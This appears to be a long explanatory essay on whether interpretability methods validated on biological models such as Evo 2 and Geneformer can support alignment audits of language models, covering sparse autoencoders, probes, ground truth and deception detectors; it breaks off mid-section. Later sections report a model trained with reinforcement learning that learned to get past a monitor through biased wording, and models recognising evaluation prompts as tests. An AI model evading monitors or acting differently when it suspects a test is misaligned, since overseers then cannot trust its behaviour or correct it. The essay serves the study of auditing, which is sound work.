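# Does interpretability validated on biological models help audit language models for misalignment?

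## Reading a biology model and auditing a language model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers developed many of the current techniques on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and now also apply them to networks that model DNA, proteins and cells. In biology, the aim is mostly scientific, because a network that predicts DNA well may contain regularities worth knowing about. AI safety researchers want to audit language models, checking whether a model has a goal that its developers did not intend and that it does not disclose. People disagree about whether success in biology gives any reason to trust the same tools for auditing.

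### What a biological foundation model learns to do

A biological foundation model is a large network trained on DNA, protein or gene-expression data to predict missing or next items. Evo 2 is trained on DNA, ESM-2 on proteins, and scGPT and Geneformer on gene-expression data, which measure how active each gene is in a cell.

DNA makes the simplest example, because one can write it as a text in an alphabet of four letters, A, C, G and T, one for each nucleotide. During training the network receives the opening letters of a stretch of genome, $s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1}$, and returns four probabilities for the letter that comes next. The training procedure compares these with the true letter and computes a penalty, which it adds up over all positions:

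$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The penalty is 0.36 if the network gave the true letter a probability of 0.7, 1.39 if it guessed blindly and gave it 0.25, and 2.30 if it confidently chose wrong and gave it only 0.1. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats with more DNA. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes.

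The training data contain only letters, with no labels showing where the genes are. But inside a gene, the letters come in triplets that code for the building blocks of a protein, and the third letter of a triplet follows different statistics from the first. A network therefore gets a lower penalty if its internal numbers track the position within the triplet, so biological structure can end up in its parameters.

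A language model learns from the same formula, with words or pieces of words in place of nucleotides. The resemblance extends to use. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, biologists gave an earlier Evo model part of a gene that many microbes share and had it generate the rest, much as one might give a chatbot half a sentence. Some DNA models learn from a variant of the task. In *RAGenome* (2026) the training procedure hides a random set of letters $M$, usually around 15% of them, and the network predicts these from everything that remains visible, on both sides of the gap:

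$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_{\backslash M})$$

The two kinds of model also differ in how they are used and trained. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, a post on its study of the DNA model with the Arc Institute, which built it, notes that a user can prompt a language model towards a desired behaviour, while a DNA model takes in and gives out only nucleotides. Chatbots have also usually gone through a further stage of training, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes. A second network that imitates human judgement scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Auditors worry about this stage because it rewards whatever looks good to an imperfect judge.

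### Activations, features and probes

A neural network computes in layers. For every position in the input, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which the next layer uses to compute its own list. These numbers are the network's activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record them, but they come without labels.

A single number in the list, called a "neuron", often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at which inputs make it large tends to disappoint, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review with 29 authors. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own pattern across many neurons, provided that each comes up only rarely. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in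 a $d$-dimensional space, and such a pattern is a direction in that space.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing in the input, such as the start of a gene in a DNA model or French text in a language model. Researchers say a feature is active, or that it fires, when it responds strongly.

If researchers already know what they are looking for, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations to detect a chosen property. Suppose the property is "this letter lies in a protein-coding region". The researchers run many DNA sequences through the model, record the activation vector $x$ at each letter, attach the correct label from an existing source, and fit

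$$p(\text{coding} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $b$ is a constant, and the vector $w$ is the direction that the probe has found. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody thought to label. It also detects correlation. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, a probe can succeed on activations that have no influence on the model's output at all.

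### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network trained without labels on activations recorded from one layer of the model under study. It learns to represent each activation vector using only a few of its many thousands of features. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the version that follows, the TopK autoencoder.

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, one for each feature:

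$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ hold numbers that the autoencoder learns. TopK is the sparsity rule: it keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets every other entry to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from what is left,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

and training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy:

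$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space for feature $j$. For example, if $K = 2$ and the encoder's raw scores are 0.1, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7, TopK keeps the second and fourth, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + 2.0\,d_2 + 0.7\,d_4$. In real use, $n$ is tens of thousands or more while $K$ stays small, so the autoencoder has to learn directions that describe an activation vector well using only a few at a time.

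Older designs enforce sparsity by a different route. The baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces TopK with a function called ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, and adds a charge for every unit of activity:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The term $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for a shorter list. For Evo 2, Goodfire used a third rule, BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, so one position may use more features than another.

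A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of $n$ directions and, for any input, a short list of the active ones with their strengths. To name one of these directions, or features, someone collects the inputs on which it fires most strongly, looks for what they have in common and writes a description; language models now do much of this work. Sharkey and colleagues insist that such a description is a hypothesis until someone has tested it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee that the dictionary has recovered any particular structure.

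One way to test a description is ablation: switching off a part of the network to see what changes. With an SAE, the researcher subtracts a feature's contribution from the activations,

$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

lets the remaining layers compute as usual and compares the new output with the old. If feature $j$ tracks the position within a triplet, removing it should damage predictions inside genes and leave the rest mostly alone. The researcher can also turn the feature up, which goes by the name of steering. Both operations say something about cause, which a probe cannot. They also put the network into states that it may never enter in ordinary use, so part of any change can come from the disruption itself.

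### The two tasks, step by step

Interpreting a biology model starts from a feature. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) follow a common routine with Boltz-2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. They train an SAE on its activations and rescale each feature's strength to between 0 and 1. A feature counts as firing wherever its strength exceeds a cut-off, and they try cut-offs at steps of 0.1. They then compare the places where it fires with UniProt, a public protein database that marks, for instance, which residues (the links of the protein chain) sit inside a cell membrane.

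The comparison yields an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines how often a detector is right when it fires (precision, $P$) with how much of its target it catches (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a protein has 20 residues marked as lying in the membrane and a feature fires on 25 residues, 15 of them marked, then precision is 15/25, or 0.60, recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Migliorini and colleagues select the best feature for each annotation on one part of the data and count successes on another, because some of the thousands of features will match almost any annotation by luck. They also compute a version in which recall refers to the whole molecular complex, because a feature may fire at a single point and still mark a property of the whole complex.

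For DNA the routine is similar, with a genome annotation (a map of where genes and other known elements lie) in place of UniProt. A biologist can then change the DNA letters on which the feature fires and measure what happens in a living cell. Ablating the feature in the network tests the model instead, and the two experiments can give different results.

Anthropic defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives, meaning goals that shape its behaviour and that it does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes hidden or unintended behaviours. The two definitions differ because a behaviour need not come from an objective. A chatbot that praises every poem its users submit might have picked up the habit from polite training text, or it might have a general aim of getting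 high ratings. Only the general aim would lead us to expect flattery about business plans and medical decisions as well.

The investigator, who may be a person or another AI system, usually begins by talking to the model and noting anything odd. Other black-box tools, which need access only to inputs and outputs, put the model in unfamiliar situations. The investigator can write the first words of the model's answer and have the model complete it, or have the model generate the user's side of the conversation, where its training to withhold information may not apply. White-box tools need access to the model's internals. With an SAE, the investigator lists the features that are active while the model behaves oddly and checks whether any correspond to suspicious concepts. Sheshadri and colleagues automate a version of this. They record activations on 50 generic prompts, take the 50 strongest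 features at each position, and use a language model to discard positions where these features share no common theme. If the investigator can also see the training data, they may be able to trace a suspicious feature back to the documents that activated it.

From such clues, the investigator forms a hypothesis about the model's goal, predicts how the model would act in a new situation if the hypothesis were true, and tests the prediction. Ablation can help by showing whether the odd behaviour weakens when the suspicious feature is turned off. The investigator then decides whether the model has an undisclosed goal and, if so, what it is. The audit method has to allow for the conclusion that the model has none.

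### Ground truth

Ground truth is a record of the right answer obtained without using the model under study. UniProt entries serve as ground truth for a protein model's features when they come from laboratory work rather than from the model. No such record exists for an audit of an ordinary language model. Researchers can create one by training a goal into a model and hiding it from the auditors, as Anthropic did in a blind auditing game.

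"Ground truth" can refer to facts about a model's input or facts about the model itself, and mixing these up causes confusion. A database entry recording that a residue lies in the membrane describes the input, not how the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues use the term for a toy network whose parameters somebody wrote by hand, so the correct explanation of its workings is known in advance. A record of a goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model also concerns the model, but it shows only what they intended, and they still have to check that the training worked.

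Even with a record to score against, a new method has to beat a simpler one, called a baseline, before its score means anything. The baseline might be a single neuron from the same layer for an SAE feature, or an investigator with only a chat window for an audit.

### Method, evidence and resources

Three things might carry over from biological models to the auditing of language models, and the answer may differ for each.

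A method transfers if it works in the new domain, and we find out by trying it there and measuring the results. If a training rule for SAEs worked on DNA models, that is only a reason to try it on language models, where we still have to measure whether it improves SAEs. Methods can also transfer from language models to biology models.

Transfer of evidence means that success in the old domain raises confidence in results in the new one, including results that nobody can check directly. Probability gives this an exact form. Let $H$ be the claim that a technique gives correct readings in audits of language models, and $E$ the observation that it gave correct readings in biology. Then $E$ supports $H$ if

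$$P(E \mid H) > P(E \mid \text{not } H)$$

that is, if the biological success would have been less likely had the technique been unfit for audits. Someone can accept every biological result and still think that the two probabilities are about equal, in which case the results say nothing about audits, however good they are as biology. How far apart the two numbers lie depends on how much the tasks have in common.

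Transfer of resources means using money, people and tools from one domain in another. A company may hire interpretability researchers to work for drug developers, and the same researchers or software may later be put to work on language models. This can happen even if biology supplies no evidence about audits. Strong evidence doesn't guarantee it either, since the paid work may leave no time for anything else.

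People in this debate are often arguing about different items on this list. A researcher who says that one SAE recipe runs on both kinds of network is making a claim about method. Someone who objects that a DNA model has nothing to conceal is making a claim about evidence, which doesn't refute the first claim. An investor who expects pharmaceutical contracts to pay for safety research is making a claim about resources, which the other two don't address.

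## The argument that biological models are the right place to test interpretability

The case for testing interpretability on biology comes mainly from two people, who make it for different reasons. One is Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, the company that trained the sparse autoencoder on Evo 2. In Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he hopes for tools that would detect flattery, scheming and misleading reasoning in chatbots, all of which he thinks are hard to monitor from outside. He also calls scientific models an "excellent testbed" for new methods. These models usually learn from data gathered in the physical world, so researchers have a ground truth to benchmark against. Many of them also outperform human experts at one kind of task. Ho infers that their internal representations must be fairly sophisticated and will therefore test a method thoroughly.

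Ihor Kendiukhov, who runs a research programme on biological models at BiodynAI, argues that these models are the right place to test interpretability. He bases the argument on his *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a large set of stress tests on scGPT and Geneformer. The largest network tested, a version of Geneformer, has 316 million parameters in 18 layers, while leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. He thinks that is small enough to study exhaustively, at least in principle. Claims about such a model can also be tested, because biologists keep curated databases of gene relationships and can silence a gene in living cells to see what changes. Geneformer is also more than a toy model, since biologists built it to do useful work.

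Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. Interpretability methods improve only if researchers find out when a method has gone wrong.
2. Biology supplies such error signals, and language mostly does not.
3. The networks are alike enough that a lesson about a method in one domain holds in the other.
4. A method that has survived testing in biology therefore deserves more trust on language models.

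### Why the methods need an error signal

Most of machine learning advances by public scores, such as an image classifier's accuracy on test pictures. One bad score is enough to rule out a bad idea, so researchers can work quickly, with weak statistics, and still converge on something useful. Interpretability has no such score for whether an explanation of a network is correct. Follow-up tests reduced the great early enthusiasm for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. Something similar happened with single-neuron analysis and sparse autoencoders.

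An experiment on a computer chip shows how far a field can go wrong when it cannot check its results. Researchers applied standard tools of neuroscience, such as removing one part at a time and recording what each part responds to, to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is completely known. The analyses produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. Nobody would have noticed if the design had been unknown, as the internal workings of a language model are.

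One can accept all this and still doubt that a benchmark is the solution. Researchers can raise a score in ways that have nothing to do with understanding, and those in older sciences managed with controls, replication and a habit of asking how they might be fooling themselves. A harsher objection is that detection of scheming doesn't improve gradually, because auditors either know whether a model is scheming or they don't, and that a slightly better score on some intermediate task therefore brings them no closer.

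The harsher objection seems too strong. An auditor with an imperfect instrument still wants to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses a problem, and those rates improve gradually. Kendiukhov's practice answers the milder objection fairly well. He puts each claim through several kinds of test instead of ranking methods by a single figure, because he thinks each kind catches mistakes the others let through.

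### What biology can refute

His own test case was attention. Both scGPT and Geneformer are transformers, networks in which each position draws on the others through weighted links called attention. Several biologists had proposed that if the model attends strongly from gene A to gene B, then A probably regulates B. The idea is reasonable, and an equally reasonable idea about a language model might have gone unrefuted for years.

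In biology, a researcher can test the claim that a model's attention links show which genes regulate which. The researcher first compares the links with TRRUST, a curated database of known regulators and the genes they control, and then uses CRISPR to silence one gene in real cells and see whether its supposed target responds. The links' predictions are also compared with a baseline that ignores them and uses simple facts, such as how much each gene's activity normally varies. The researcher then checks whether adding the links improves a prediction based on such facts, and whether the apparent signal disappears after accounting for genes that rise and fall together without one regulating the other. Next, the researcher switches off the parts of the network that supposedly encode the regulatory links and confirms that this changed the model's internal values, since removing an inactive part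 is uninformative. Finally, the researcher repeats the tests in other cell types and on a second model. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* reports that the attention links failed, adding essentially nothing to the simple facts about each gene, and offers the tests as a reusable quality-control standard for models of this type.

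However, most of these records describe cells, not the network. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) raises the objection that interpretability explains the model and not the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against mistaking a mechanism inside a model for one in nature, and recommends treating such findings only as hypotheses to test in independent experiments. Both works are about scientific discovery, but the same gap between model and world is a problem for a testbed. If a method reports no regulatory links and the database lists hundreds, the method may have missed them, or the network may never have learned them, in which case the method is right but gets scored as wrong.

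Kendiukhov runs into this problem and admits that his data cannot fully settle it. He partly addresses it by looking at what the model can do. If it accurately predicts the effect of silencing a gene, it must have learned something about regulation, whether or not any tool can find it, so performance sets a minimum for what there is to find. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, gives a more philosophical answer in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He points out that Newton's laws and velocity both describe the world, even though the laws don't exist in it as objects and falling things have no concept of velocity. A feature that belongs to the network's own algorithm can correspond to reality in the same way. This answer is more helpful to someone who hopes to learn biology from the network than to someone evaluating an interpretability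 method, who still needs to know which features the network uses.

Kendiukhov makes the whole proposal conditional on not treating the databases as perfect truth. When a database is incomplete, a worse detector can get a higher score. Suppose 20 residues of a protein lie in a cell membrane but the database lists only 12 of them. A feature that fires on all 20 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 12/20, so its F1 score is 0.75. A feature that fires only on the 12 listed residues has an F1 score of 1, despite missing the other eight.

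Real databases have gaps of this kind, and the gaps are not random. Well-studied genes have more entries, and databases mostly record what is present, so a feature that tracks the absence of something is hard to label. Some records also come from algorithms rather than experiments. Dan Balsam, a founder of Goodfire, notes in the same interview that people designed the algorithms behind genome annotations with strong prior assumptions, and that some work extremely well and others don't. A network that agrees with such an annotation may only have rediscovered the algorithm. Kendiukhov writes that a feature that matches nothing in the databases may reflect new biology, an incomplete record, a mixture of several concepts, a laboratory artefact or a failed interpretation. He wants researchers to compare features against controls with equally well-documented genes, and to allow "currently unknown"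 as a label.

Ho's two reasons also conflict here, because where a model goes beyond human knowledge, there is no record yet to check it against. Balsam says the language models that label features can only offer explanations that were in their training data, and for many features of a genome model, those data contained none. He proposes starting with the features that the inputs alone explain, then moving on to others with help from domain experts.

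Experiments can close part of the gap, because when a feature suggests a new biological fact, somebody can test it in the laboratory. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's funding announcement of February 2026, describes a precedent from outside biology, in which McGrath and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to a grandmaster. But such checks are slow and come one at a time, and error signals are plentiful and easy to get only where people already know the answers.

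### Whether the networks are alike enough

The third step has some practical support. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on activations from layer 26 of Evo 2, using techniques it had developed while interpreting language models. On the podcast Latent Space, its staff described applying the same tools to genomics, medical imaging and materials, partly to find cases where a model relies on a spurious correlation. The activations of these networks evidently have enough in common for one set of tools to produce readable results from all of them.

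Ho sees a deeper resemblance between biological and language models in how they represent information. Goodfire recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, where related species lie close together on a curved surface. Other researchers found that language models store numbers along a helix, a spiral that returns to the same angle after a fixed number of steps. The model can then add by rotating, as one adds hours on a clock face. Ho takes these cases to suggest that networks tend to learn concise representations that people can understand.

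A spiral of numbers and a tree of species are limited evidence that different networks learn the same things. The two shapes came from different data and serve different purposes, and they may have in common only that both were tidy enough to publish. The architectures also differ, since Evo 2 is not a standard transformer but combines attention with a large share of convolutional layers, which scan a sequence with learned filters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, lists the idea that different networks learn the same things as one of the field's core hypotheses, alongside superposition.

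The single-cell work is better evidence of convergence, but of something narrower. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared how features influence one another in Geneformer and scGPT, which differ in design and training. The paper interprets several patterns found in both as probably universal in how transformers process biological data, a conclusion that rests on two models and is limited to biology. It also found that training the autoencoder on cells from many tissues, with the model unchanged, raised the share of biologically coherent connections by 16 percentage points. The choice of interpretability tool can therefore substantially change the results, and when two networks look alike under the same tool, some of the similarity may come from the tool.

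An advocate can fall back on a weaker premise that is easier to defend, which is that a method fails in both kinds of network for the same reason, even if their representations differ. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that an activation vector is a sum of a few straight directions, and curved representations break that assumption in any network. Evo 2 represents the tree of species as a curved shape, and language models represent numbers on a helix and the days of the week on a circle. If work on Evo 2 showed how an autoencoder splits a curve into fragments, that would be a good reason to look for the same problem in language models, because the cause lies in the autoencoder's math.

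Other lessons rest on a measured number without such an explanation, and they are much less safe to carry over to language models. Kendiukhov found that ranking a network's parts by switching them off one at a time can mislead when the parts interact. His formula for the error applies to any transformer, but he says he measured the size of the error only in biological models.

Because Geneformer is small, Kendiukhov could trace all 4,065 active features in one of its layers. He found that many of the most connected features had no biological label, so his earlier sample, drawn from labelled features, had missed them. He probably couldn't have learned this from a sample, but a sample is usually all that an auditor will have for a language model a thousand times larger. Researchers can measure what sampling misses in a small network by studying every feature, but the auditor still has to guess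 how much it misses in a large one.

### From surviving biology to trust in a language model

If the first three steps hold, how much does a pass in biology add? Let $H$ again be the claim that a method is fit for audits, and start at even odds. Suppose a fit method would pass the biological tests 90% of the time, and an unfit one 60% of the time because the tests are easier in some respects than an audit. (These figures are invented.) Then

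$$P(H \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.60$$

$$P(H \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.20$$

A pass raises the estimate by 10 points and a failure lowers it by 30, because fit methods rarely fail but many unfit methods pass. Under assumptions like these, the testbed is mostly useful for ruling out methods.

The conclusion depends on the 60% figure. If it were 90%, neither result would carry any information. Kendiukhov counts it as an attraction of the field that someone studying a cell model is not probing a system that might be strategically deceiving them. But this is one reason to raise the figure, because a method whose only weakness is that a deceptive model can fool it would pass every biological test.

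The advocate's best answer is that the mistakes interpretability researchers have made are mostly more basic. They omitted a simple baseline, matched a feature to a label by chance, or credited a part of the network that the network didn't need. Tests on biological models catch these mistakes, and a method that makes them shouldn't be used in an audit either. This seems right, and it supports a figure lower than 90%, but it leaves open how much of the risk in a real audit comes from these basic mistakes.

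### Shared models, synthetic tasks and direct comparison

Other teams couldn't use much of the existing work as a test, because each team picks its own model, data and standard of success. Kendiukhov lists 109 open problems, and solving one group of them would turn biology into a proper testbed.

He wants everyone to study a small set of reference models, as geneticists have studied the fruit fly, so that findings accumulate. Researchers would share stored activations and intervention results so that other teams don't have to rerun the models, and would publish failed replications alongside successes. For his own work he prefers single-cell models to protein structure predictors such as AlphaFold, because he thinks most of the value of structure predictors is already in their outputs.

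The synthetic tasks are meant to remove ambiguity about what the network learned. A researcher invents a mechanism, such as gene C switching on only when A is on and B is off, simulates many thousands of cells that obey it, trains a small network on them, and checks whether the interpretability method recovers the rule. But the researcher knows only the rule behind the data, and the network may have learned a shortcut. If B happens to be off in nearly every simulated cell, "C follows A" predicts almost as well. If the network learned that instead, a method that reports "C follows A" is right about the network even though it misses the researcher's rule. Kendiukhov asks for tasks that pin down the mechanism behind the network's predictions as well as the one behind the data. This is much harder, because a researcher can't be sure what an ordinarily trained network learned, and a network forced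 to follow a chosen rule may not resemble any that people use.

A version of the second option already exists for language. InterpBench is a collection of tasks, each with its own transformer that contains a known computation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses it alongside tasks on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, where the reference is a circuit (a set of connected parts) that earlier researchers had proposed. The paper also gives an idea of how much care Kendiukhov's third proposal, a direct comparison of methods on identical models, would take. Its experiments used 30 random seeds and the same 100 validation prompts and 100 held-out prompts for the candidates they compared. They matched candidates by size only within one type of unit, because a whole attention head and a single connection between parts are not interchangeable.

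A biological version would put probes, attention analysis, sparse autoencoders and several causal methods through the same trials. Living systems are full of duplicated genes and parallel pathways, so they would be a demanding test for any method that removes one part at a time and looks for damage. Kendiukhov also has a scale for the results. At the lowest level, a biological property can be decoded from the activations. At higher levels, a feature adds something beyond simple baselines, then intervening on it changes the model's computation, then it holds across other data, models or species. At the highest level, it predicts an unknown fact that a later experiment confirms. He thinks most of the hard work is in the middle levels. The argument for transfer would be stronger if language-model results had to be placed on the same scale, since papers in both fields use words like "causal"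 and "mechanistic" for very different amounts of evidence.

### What the two advocates claim

Ho mainly claims that the methods transfer, so researchers can develop and benchmark tools where they can check the results against known facts, then use those tools on chatbots. He also cites the tree of life in Evo 2 as a reason to expect that networks in general are understandable. A sceptic could accept this evidence about networks without believing that any particular tool reads them correctly. Goodfire says in its funding announcement that its research directions will bring empirical feedback from real models and applications. This is also a claim about method, though customers pay for some of the work.

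Kendiukhov advocates biological models as a testbed, but he chose biology partly to avoid speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. He thinks a deep understanding of how general-purpose models work could show developers which parts to scale up, and that an early, weak superintelligence might use interpretability to improve itself. In his view, a better model of gene expression speeds up medicine without making a general agent more capable. He has two other reasons that have little to do with auditing chatbots. He wants to inspect biological models themselves for hazardous knowledge, and he hopes they will yield discoveries that eventually make people more intelligent, and so better at solving alignment.

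He still claims that his methods transfer, since he recommends his baselines and diagnostics to anyone who does interpretability and expects some results to generalise to language models. This is in tension with his reason for leaving that field, because the better his methods transfer, the more they help people understand the systems he would rather leave alone. He could answer that a test that exposes a bad tool is less dangerous than a new tool that works. Many of the methods he recommends are such tests, but the 109 problems also include many new tools.

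He is cautious about the evidence, and has said that the size of the ablation error is untested. But he urges people who like interpretability to work on biological models instead of language models. When he announced the list, his programme had no funding and could not pay those who joined.

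## The argument that success in biology says little about hidden goals

A sceptic can accept that tests on biological models expose bad interpretability methods and still deny that passing those tests is any reason to trust a method in an audit. This argument has three premises. First, a feature for a gene boundary refers to something outside the model, while a goal is a fact about the model itself. Second, an auditor often has to conclude that a goal is absent, whereas papers on biological models mostly report what researchers found. Third, a language model may behave differently when someone is examining it, which nobody expects of a genome model. If all three hold, a tool that cannot detect goals would pass the biological tests almost as often as one that can. In the invented example above, the pass rate for unfit methods should then be close to 90% instead of 60%, and 90% is the rate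 at which a pass carries no information.

### Facts about the world and dispositions of the model

If a feature in a DNA model is labeled as firing where genes begin, researchers can check the label against a genome annotation. No such reference exists for a chatbot feature labeled as firing when the chatbot puts its users' approval ahead of the truth. An auditor has to interpret all of the chatbot's words, actions and activations before they count as evidence about a goal.

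Some features in language models can be checked against ground truth, as features in biological models can. Language models have features for French text, arithmetic and particular places, and a French reader, a calculator and an atlas can check those about as well as an annotation checks a gene. Language is messier, though. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the word "Socrates" in the old syllogism about mortality. It is a person's name, the subject of a premise and a placeholder in a pattern of reasoning, so a feature that fires on it has several possible labels. But all of these labels describe the text, so a researcher can tell them apart by editing it, for instance by putting Plato into the syllogism or Socrates into a recipe.

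Biological models also have properties that no database records. A cell model may have learned to recognise which laboratory processed a sample, and may use that to predict the cell's type. The prediction would then change if another laboratory had processed the same cells. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, meaning a fact about what something would do in given circumstances. For example, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did.

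So the useful distinction is between facts about the world and dispositions of the model, and both biology and language include cases of each. The sceptic can no longer simply contrast biology with language, but most of the argument still holds, because the well-known results on DNA and protein models (features for genes, membranes, the tree of species) concern facts about the world. The distinction also suggests a test for the advocate to try. A researcher can alter the traces that a laboratory leaves in the data and see whether the cell model's prediction changes. An interpretability tool that had predicted the change would have passed a test on a disposition of the model.

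A goal is harder to identify than a habit of this kind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so anyone who knows two of them can usually guess the third. We can assume that an animal wants food, safety and a mate, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model we know neither the beliefs nor the desires, and if the model only produces text, that text is the only behaviour we can observe. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps us predict its behaviour. They allow that several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict equally well, with no further fact about which one is correct. If so, some questions about a model's goals have no exact answer, even with better tools.

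### On which side a deception feature falls

A feature labelled "deception" could detect either a topic in the text or the model's own behaviour. Many such features probably fire on text about deception, such as a novel with a con artist in it or a question about phishing emails. Readers can check whether a passage describes a lie. But an auditor wants a feature that fires when the model itself is deceiving someone, and a feature that responds to con artists in novels may not fire then. To establish that a feature does what the auditor wants, researchers need clear examples of the model deceiving and of it being honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field doesn't have them.

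The examples they want are of strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring something about. A poker player, for instance, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. A stick insect fools predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Some cases are harder to classify. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have been trying to make its owner believe it needed to go out, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation looks more likely.

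Many cases in language models are like that of the dog. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, reinforcement learning trained a model to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing something or have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

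Role-play can also be mistaken for dishonesty. MASK, an honesty benchmark, gives the model roles such as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this role, it assured the President that everything was secure, which the benchmark would mark as dishonest. But the answer also included stage directions about the agent's posture and gaze, which suggests that the model was writing fiction. Smith and colleagues then asked several models whether such prompts looked like ones a deployed system would receive. The larger and newer models mostly said no, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

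Prompts can also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The wording "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. If the plain statement changed the model's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and it would be wrong for an experiment to score it as a lie.

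A detector that scored well on a mixture of such cases might have learned to recognise fiction, obedience or a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues consider narrowing the target to known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and states the opposite. This makes part of the problem easier, because researchers can check whether a statement is true, but they still have to establish what the model believes. Another option is to use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is clear. Smith and colleagues regard this as sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But a detector built from those cases may detect only the written statement.

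There may also be no deception feature to find. A chess program can often play a discovered attack (a move that unmasks an attack by another piece) without any component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. Deception in a language model could similarly occur without a component that represents deception. The post *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* predicted that even many more interpretability results would not lead to a reliable detector, which one commenter called poorly calibrated. The commenter has a point, since nobody knows how such features would turn out. Smith and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to defend: detectors may well generalise from simple cases to strategic deception, but nobody can currently test whether they have.

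An experimenter might get a few reliable labels by changing the situation slightly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. If a model's false statements stop whenever the listener already knows the truth, they probably depend on what the listener believes. This resembles confirming a new biological fact in the laboratory and is just as slow.

### How researchers check a feature's label

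Even for features that track facts about the text, the checking in language models is weaker than it looks, because another language model usually does it. One model writes the label, and a second, the scorer, has to predict the feature's behaviour on further passages from the label alone. In simulation, the scorer estimates how strongly the feature fires on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. In detection, the scorer judges whether a passage contains what the label describes. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. The usual score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

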